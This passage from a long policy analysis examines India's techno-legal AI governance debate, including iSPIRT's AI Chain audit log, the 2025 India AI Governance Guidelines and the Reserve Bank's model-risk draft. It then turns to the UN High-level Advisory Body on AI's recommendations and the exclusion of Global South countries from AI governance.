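One detail of the design raises Matthan's worry about tracking again. Subodh Sharma's post describes linking each person's ID to her data and her consent artefact, so the chain would track people as well as companies. He argues that access would be subject to law and oversight, and that the Supreme Court's *Puttaswamy* judgment on privacy allows proportionate measures with a legitimate aim. He may be right about the law, but Rajni's privacy would then depend on officials obeying rules and on someone checking that they do, which is the kind of regulation iSPIRT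 considers unworkable at India's scale.

### What the log cannot settle

The developer looks guilty from the log, but whether it is at fault depends on facts that no receipt contains. The lender may never have announced the correction, or the contract may have made the bank responsible for testing the model. It's also possible that a model trained on the corrected data would have refused Rajni too, and someone would have to retrain the model to find out. Even then, a court would have to decide what each firm owed her.

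Subodh Sharma acknowledges most of this. He writes that the chain does not remove the need for legal process or assess bias, fairness or safety. If the model had learned from accurate data to refuse vendors in Rajni's district, every receipt would be valid, and someone would still have to decide whether a bank may treat her that way. Similarly, a receipt can show which diagnostic model a hospital used, but not whether the model was safe enough to use on patients.

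He calls the evidence "indisputable", which goes too far. A Merkle proof shows that nobody has changed a receipt since it entered the log, but not that the receipt was true in the first place. If the developer trained on version 1 but wrote "version 2", the log would preserve the false receipt. Training in a confidential clean room could reduce this risk, because the agreed code could write the receipt instead of the developer. A bank that runs a model on its own computers would be harder to check.

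Firms that never join the chain leave no receipts, as Subodh Sharma also acknowledges. If the developer bought extra data from a broker outside the chain, the log would lack the records an investigator needed. iSPIRT's favourite precedent is the use of public logs, built on Merkle trees, to help keep the organisations that issue website security certificates honest. Those logs work largely because Chrome and Apple reject certificates that aren't in them. AI Chain would need a gatekeeper with similar power, but the post proposes light audits by an industry self-regulatory organisation, which would have little power over a firm that chose not to take part.

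### What the Guidelines adopted

The January report drew more than 2,500 submissions. In July 2025 the ministry appointed a drafting committee, including Matthan and Sharad Sharma, to review them. Four months later the ministry published the *India AI Governance Guidelines*.

The committee kept the techno-legal idea but gave it a smaller role, recommending such tools "to buttress existing policy choices, regulatory instruments, and voluntary measures". It added that the tools tend to work best when they have already been tested, and that regulators should use them where the objective is clear and many people stand to benefit. Suggested uses include authenticating images and videos and bringing more transparency to automated decisions that affect someone's livelihood, which could cover Rajni's loan.

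The committee preferred a graded system, in which a firm's liability depends on its function, the level of risk and whether it took due care. It did not recommend liability chains built from artefacts. It wanted the government to amend the Information Technology Act of 2000 to clarify how the law classifies AI developers and deployers. It also asked for much more transparency about who does what in the supply chain. Something like AI Chain could help with that, but fault would be determined by law.

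The committee saw no need for a separate AI law for now. It thought existing laws on data protection, consumer protection and crime could deal with many of the harms, provided regulators enforced them. Companies would also adopt voluntary commitments, some of which regulators might later make compulsory. According to LexisNexis, Balaraman Ravindran, the professor who chaired the committee, said it had avoided the word "regulation" so that nobody would think it wanted to throttle AI adoption.

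The committee was firmer about the risk of losing control of AI systems. It recommended human oversight at critical decision points, so that a person can review or override an output before it causes harm. Where machines act too fast for that, as in high-speed trading, it suggested circuit breakers and other automatic limits. Critical sectors would also need regular monitoring, testing and audit trails.

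All this is some way from the volunteers' claim that techno-legal regulation is the only scalable way. The committee did borrow their language. Its statement that "digital architecture enforces what law requires" closely follows a line in their first reply, which it cites. But it puts the law first, and it prefers tools with a track record, whereas the volunteers thought technology was most useful when the failures were still unknown. It also asks for human judgment, which the volunteers expected to be in short supply. (Sharad Sharma sat on both official bodies, but their documents are collective and don't show how far he shares the volunteers' stronger view.)

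The committee's position is sounder. Even by iSPIRT's account, people still have to decide questions of fault, fairness and safety when AI Chain is used. If India expanded the log without expanding its courts and regulators, the main result would be a larger backlog of well-documented complaints.

The reliance on voluntary measures is harder to defend. Discussing the January report, Sridhar had warned that voluntary commitments depend on the goodwill of technology companies. The problem is worse with a log because careless banks can stay out, which would leave the fewest records where harm is most likely.

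### From guidelines towards law

iSPIRT remained close to the policy process. On 22 December 2025 it helped to organise an official roundtable on techno-legal regulation, together with the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, and a research centre that Ravindran heads at IIT Madras. Sood said that India was ready to adopt the approach, according to New Kerala's *India's AI Governance Shift* (2025). Ravindran and iSPIRT's Hari Subramanian moderated the discussion. Sood's office promised a white paper on techno-legal regulation that would take in the participants' suggestions. In February 2026 a government explainer from the Press Information Bureau described the whole national framework as "principle-based, techno-legal", which gives the technology a larger role than the drafting committee had.

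In April the ministry set up a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise the new inter-ministerial group that coordinates AI policy. Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India’s AI Governance Framework* (2026) lists the ministry's secretary as chair, Ravindran and the director of IIT Gandhinagar as members, and representatives of three industry associations. Industry therefore holds half of the reported seats, and the list does not include iSPIRT or any civil society group. When the January subcommittee proposed a technical secretariat, the Centre for Internet & Society asked the government to consider including civil society members and capping industry's share of the seats.

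The decision to do without an AI law soon came into doubt. On 11 June 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the Press Trust of India that the country needed a new law specifically for AI because so much had changed since Parliament passed the Information Technology Act. Nadkarni (2026) wrote in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that his statement seemed to contradict the government's earlier position, and that the new provisions might become part of a long-planned overhaul of the Act rather than a separate law.

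The government was already introducing binding rules piecemeal. In February it had amended its rules for online platforms to deal with AI-generated content, according to *India's AI Governance Regime* (Krishnamurthy, 2026). The ministry also continued to develop techno-legal tools, including the draft Handbook for DEPA for AI Training. But the Handbook's safeguards are for training data and would not help Rajni find out who was responsible for a refusal.

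Draft guidance from the Reserve Bank of India comes closer to her case. The central bank asked for comments on it on 24 June. It covers how lenders should manage the risks of their models, including AI models they get from other companies. A lender that has to answer for an outside model has its own reason to ask the developer which data went into it. Unlike an industry body, the Reserve Bank can enforce its demands, so it is the obvious candidate if AI Chain is ever to have a gatekeeper for loans.

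## The UN advisory body and the Global South's part in AI governance

The Reserve Bank can make demands of Indian lenders, but it also buys AI for itself. In 2023 it wanted AI tools to help it supervise thousands of financial firms, and it shortlisted seven foreign companies for the job. Parminder Jeet Singh, probably with Sharad Sharma as co-author, objected that April in the Hindustan Times. An Indian digital rights group has republished the article as IT for Change's *An ‘Atmanirbhar’ AI Will Benefit India. Here’s Why*. ("Atmanirbhar" means self-reliant.)

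The evidence that Sharma co-wrote the article is mixed. The newspaper's web address for it names both Sharma and Singh. A footnote in AI Now Institute's *Analyzing India's AI Industrial Policy* reproduces that address but credits only Singh, and so does IT for Change's *Full List of Publications* (2024). A newspaper is unlikely to put a second name in an address by accident, so a joint byline seems likely.

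The article mainly argues that contracts with foreign suppliers give too little protection. They usually stop a supplier from taking personal data, but anonymised data also show patterns in India's finances, and these patterns could give foreign firms an unfair advantage or be used as a weapon by hostile actors. Dependence is also hard to undo once a system is in place. The article therefore recommends that the central bank build up its own staff, divide the work among several contractors and favour Indian firms.

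Dividing the work is good advice for any buyer. The preference for Indian firms is harder to justify, because the article also presents it as an achievement that foreign central banks hire Indian companies for the same task, which by its own reasoning is a mistake. The point about patterns is also a problem for iSPIRT, because differential privacy does not hide them. A foreign company that trained a model through DEPA could still learn a lot about the Indian economy.

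### Data as bargaining power

Sharma is clearly the speaker in *If we play AI right, it'll lift many Indians out of poverty*, a France 24 television interview. It dates from early February 2025, since the presenter looks ahead to the Paris AI summit, which ended on the 11th.

Sharma told France 24 that India is "data rich even before it's economically rich". Today's AI learns from public data that anyone can collect. He expects the next generation of AI to learn from health records, school results and spending patterns, and he thinks India's DPI lets developers use these records without exposing the people in them. The benefits he had in mind were better health, better schooling and loans for small businesses that cannot get them now.

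Sharma described two possible futures. In one, AI becomes a source of state power for China and the United States, and countries such as India and France need "strategic autonomy" to avoid becoming client states. In the other, AI spreads widely, like thousands of fireflies. When the presenter replied that people had once made the same promise about the internet, Sharma pointed to payments, where Google is a big player in India but operates on Indian terms.

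The comparison with payments has limits. Google has to accept India's terms because only regulated banks can move money over UPI. India has no such leverage over a company that trains its models in California. Data could provide it, if Indian records prove valuable enough and hard enough to get elsewhere. Sharma's case for sovereignty therefore depends heavily on DEPA for AI Training, which is still unproven.

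Sharma also cited MOSIP, the open-source identity platform inspired by Aadhaar, as proof that other countries want India's approach. He told France 24 that 26 countries had adopted it and that 943 million citizens were "signed up to use it". Later in 2025, in Outlook Business' *India Has Missed The Bus to Scale UPI Globally*, he gave nearly the same number, 948 million, for the people who could benefit from it. About 132 million had used it, which is a seventh of the number he gave on television but still impressive for a platform created in 2018.

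In the same interview he admitted that India had missed its chance to take UPI abroad, and that Brazil had built its own version and exported that instead. He wanted to move earlier with DEPA. He called DEPA one of the key reasons India was invited to co-chair the Paris summit, although India's size seems a simpler explanation.

Sharma advised India to skip a generation of AI models. He told Outlook Business that India has already lost the battle over large language models and should work on what comes next, such as neuro-symbolic computing, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. UPI did overtake older payment networks in this way. But a country that skips a generation has to use someone else's models in the meantime, which is the dependence Sharma warns about. Skipping a generation is also a bet that the next kind of AI won't need the skills and computing power that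 the current leaders already have.

### Loss of control

France 24's presenter asked Sharma whether humanity was "creating the tools of our own downfall", and whether AI kept him up at night. He said it did, and warned that children could become a "lost generation" through AI pornography, gambling and gaming. He did not mention AI systems escaping human control in that interview.

One of Sharma's remarks does bear on that risk, though. He called it a misconception that any regime could stop AI models from spreading, because a trained model is a set of numbers that someone can copy to a USB stick. He is right about models whose developers publish those numbers, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. But a company that keeps its model secret can still decide who uses it, and a government can set conditions before the company releases it. His argument is therefore a much stronger objection to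 trying to recall a dangerous model than to checking it before release.

### The Advisory Body

Sharma was one of 39 members of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI. The members came from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, and the UN chose them from more than 2,000 nominations. They served as individuals and had twelve months from 26 October 2023 to recommend how the world should govern AI.

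The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists a government adviser from Kenya, a digital rights campaigner from Pakistan and an engineer from the University of the West Indies, so the Global South had a real presence on the body. The companies whose power was under discussion were also represented, with executives from Microsoft and OpenAI as members and a senior vice president of Google as one of the two co-chairs.

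The interim report, published in December 2023, set out five principles. AI governance should be inclusive, serve the public interest, develop in step with data governance, involve all countries, and rest on the UN Charter and human rights law. The members also listed seven jobs that international institutions might do, from monitoring the science to enforcing rules.

More than 250 written submissions followed. The members later reported that contributors wanted more detail on how the principles would work, firmer action on concentrated market power and specific rules for data. Some asked for a new institution with "muscle and teeth".

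*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, addressed these criticisms unevenly. It made a separate recommendation on data. On market power, it suggested competition law as a possible workshop topic. It did not recommend an institution with enforcement powers. Others who gave feedback had warned that enforcement would first need a treaty, and the members decided against proposing an international AI agency for now, while acknowledging that graver risks could change that decision.

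They treated loss of control in a similar way. In a poll of 348 AI experts for the report, fewer than half were concerned or very concerned about unintended harms from autonomous systems over the following eighteen months. The members suggested that governments might debate a ban on uncontrollable AI, but did not propose one. (The report represents a "majority consensus", so it is no guide to what Sharma or any other member thought on a particular point.)

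### Who was left out

For their best-known finding, the members counted which countries had joined each of seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's and G20's AI principles and the declaration from Britain's 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none.

The fact that only seven countries took part in all seven initiatives is less revealing than it looks, because one initiative was a G7 statement, limited to G7 members. The number of countries that took part in none, 118, is a better measure of exclusion. It includes 48 of 54 African countries, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but none of the 29 in the group of Western European and similar states. Some of the initiatives are still open to new participants, but the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI doubted that this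 would bring everyone in quickly enough.

India belongs to the G20, so it is not one of the 118. When it speaks for the Global South on AI, it already has a place in some forums that those countries are not part of.

### Seven recommendations

| Recommendation | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Report yearly on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks |
| Policy dialogue | Bring governments, companies and civil society together twice a year |
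| Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and technical standards, and look for gaps |
| Capacity development network | Link training centres that share expertise, computing power and data |
| Global fund | Help pay for computing, data and models where countries cannot afford them |
| Data framework | Agree principles for training data and ways to exchange it |
| AI office | Support the other six from inside the UN Secretariat |

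None of the seven mentions DPI, though it appears elsewhere in the report as one of the things a World Bank programme pays for. The members wrote more about electricity and internet connections, without which a developing country cannot run a data centre or even use cloud-based AI reliably.

The members' views are closer to Sharma's on the structure of the market and on data. They contrasted a future in which fewer and fewer companies build ever larger models with one in which many small and medium-sized models work together, and they wanted to make the second more likely. Five months later, Sharma described a similar choice between state power and fireflies.

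The data framework would include model agreements for sharing data across borders, "potentially as techno-legal protocols". "Techno-legal" is iSPIRT's favourite term, and DEPA's electronic contracts would be an obvious example. But the report doesn't credit the phrase to Sharma or anyone else, and 39 people contributed to the text.

The same recommendation also proposes global marketplaces where developers could obtain anonymised data to train models, which is hard to reconcile with the case for self-reliance. Sharma's 2022 paper with Tiwari and others would allow much of this, since it exempted most anonymised data from consent. The Hindustan Times article, however, warned against letting foreign companies see the patterns in anonymised Indian data, and a global marketplace would put such patterns up for sale. The framework leaves open which datasets would be too sensitive to export and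 who would decide.

### Computing power and money

A government can take part in AI governance and still lack the means to build AI. The Advisory Body found that no developing country hosted any of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters, and that only one African country hosted any of the top 300. The members acknowledged that this is a rough measure, because most of those machines lack the chips that advanced AI needs. Two countries had half of the world's largest data centres.

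The Body's own survey suggests that poor infrastructure and limited computing power hold poorer countries back more than a lack of meetings does. About 70 experts rated thirteen obstacles to these countries getting economic and social benefits from AI. Lack of access to computing power averaged 4.44 out of 5, just behind poor technological infrastructure. A lack of international governance and standards came last at 3.71, which still counts as fairly important.

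The global fund was the members' main answer to the AI divide. They said it was "unrealistic to promise access to compute" that even rich countries struggle to buy, so they aimed instead to "put a floor under the AI divide". They estimated that the fund would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions from companies. Even the higher figure was less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023.

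It is still a lot by UN standards. The Joint SDG Fund, which supports the UN's development goals, raised $57.7 million in 2023, so the AI fund would need to raise at least six times as much every year. Private donors had given the Joint SDG Fund a total of $83,155 since 2017. AI companies might be more generous with spare computing time than other firms have been with cash, but nothing in that record suggests they would be.

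Participation does have some practical value, because countries that help to set an agenda can at least put their own concerns on it. The members noticed that subjects that particularly matter to the South, such as training data and access to computing power, rarely came up in the major initiatives. How much countries can demand depends on what they have to offer, and Sharma's answer suits India much better than most of the 118. India has a huge population and fifteen years of digital records, whereas the Advisory Body describes large parts of the world as "data poor". Smaller countries might do better by pooling their records, roughly as the three drug companies in iSPIRT's example would, but they would need to trust one another and agree on who gets the model.

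### From report to institutions

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two of the proposed institutions, the scientific panel and the policy dialogue. Both are among the cheapest of the proposals, and neither requires rich countries to share chips, money or data.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, it was the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies, academics and civil society, so the 118 countries now had a seat. The next session is due in New York in May 2027, which means the Dialogue is meeting about half as often as the Advisory Body wanted.

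The underlying imbalance persisted. Six months before the Geneva session, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) described computing power, data and talent as "heavily concentrated" and global coordination as "limited and uneven". In Geneva, Secretary-General António Guterres called for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, which suggests they did not yet have it. He also proposed a pledge on child safety, a concern Sharma had stressed on France 24.

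India made its own appeal to the Global South at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, which it organised around "people, planet and progress", as Open's *Artificial Intelligence* reported. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, attended. The Indian government argues that other developing countries have problems similar to India's. In *S. Krishnan, Secretary, Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology*, the IT ministry's top official describes sharing AI solutions with the Global South as an extension of India's work on inclusion at home, and praises the country's DPI.

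The offer is most convincing for a system like MOSIP, which a government can run itself. It is weaker for AI, because the recipient would still need chips, engineers and data, and might end up depending on India instead of the United States or China.

The summit also showed how far Indian policy had moved from Sharma's advice on language models, since the government evidently did not want to wait for the next generation of models. Sarvam AI, which the government's India AI Mission had selected to build a national model, launched two there to compete with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

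Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026 Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. That goes well beyond the Advisory Body's 2024 recommendations, which left oversight and enforcement for later. The Dialogue's session in New York falls about halfway through the one-year period he set.
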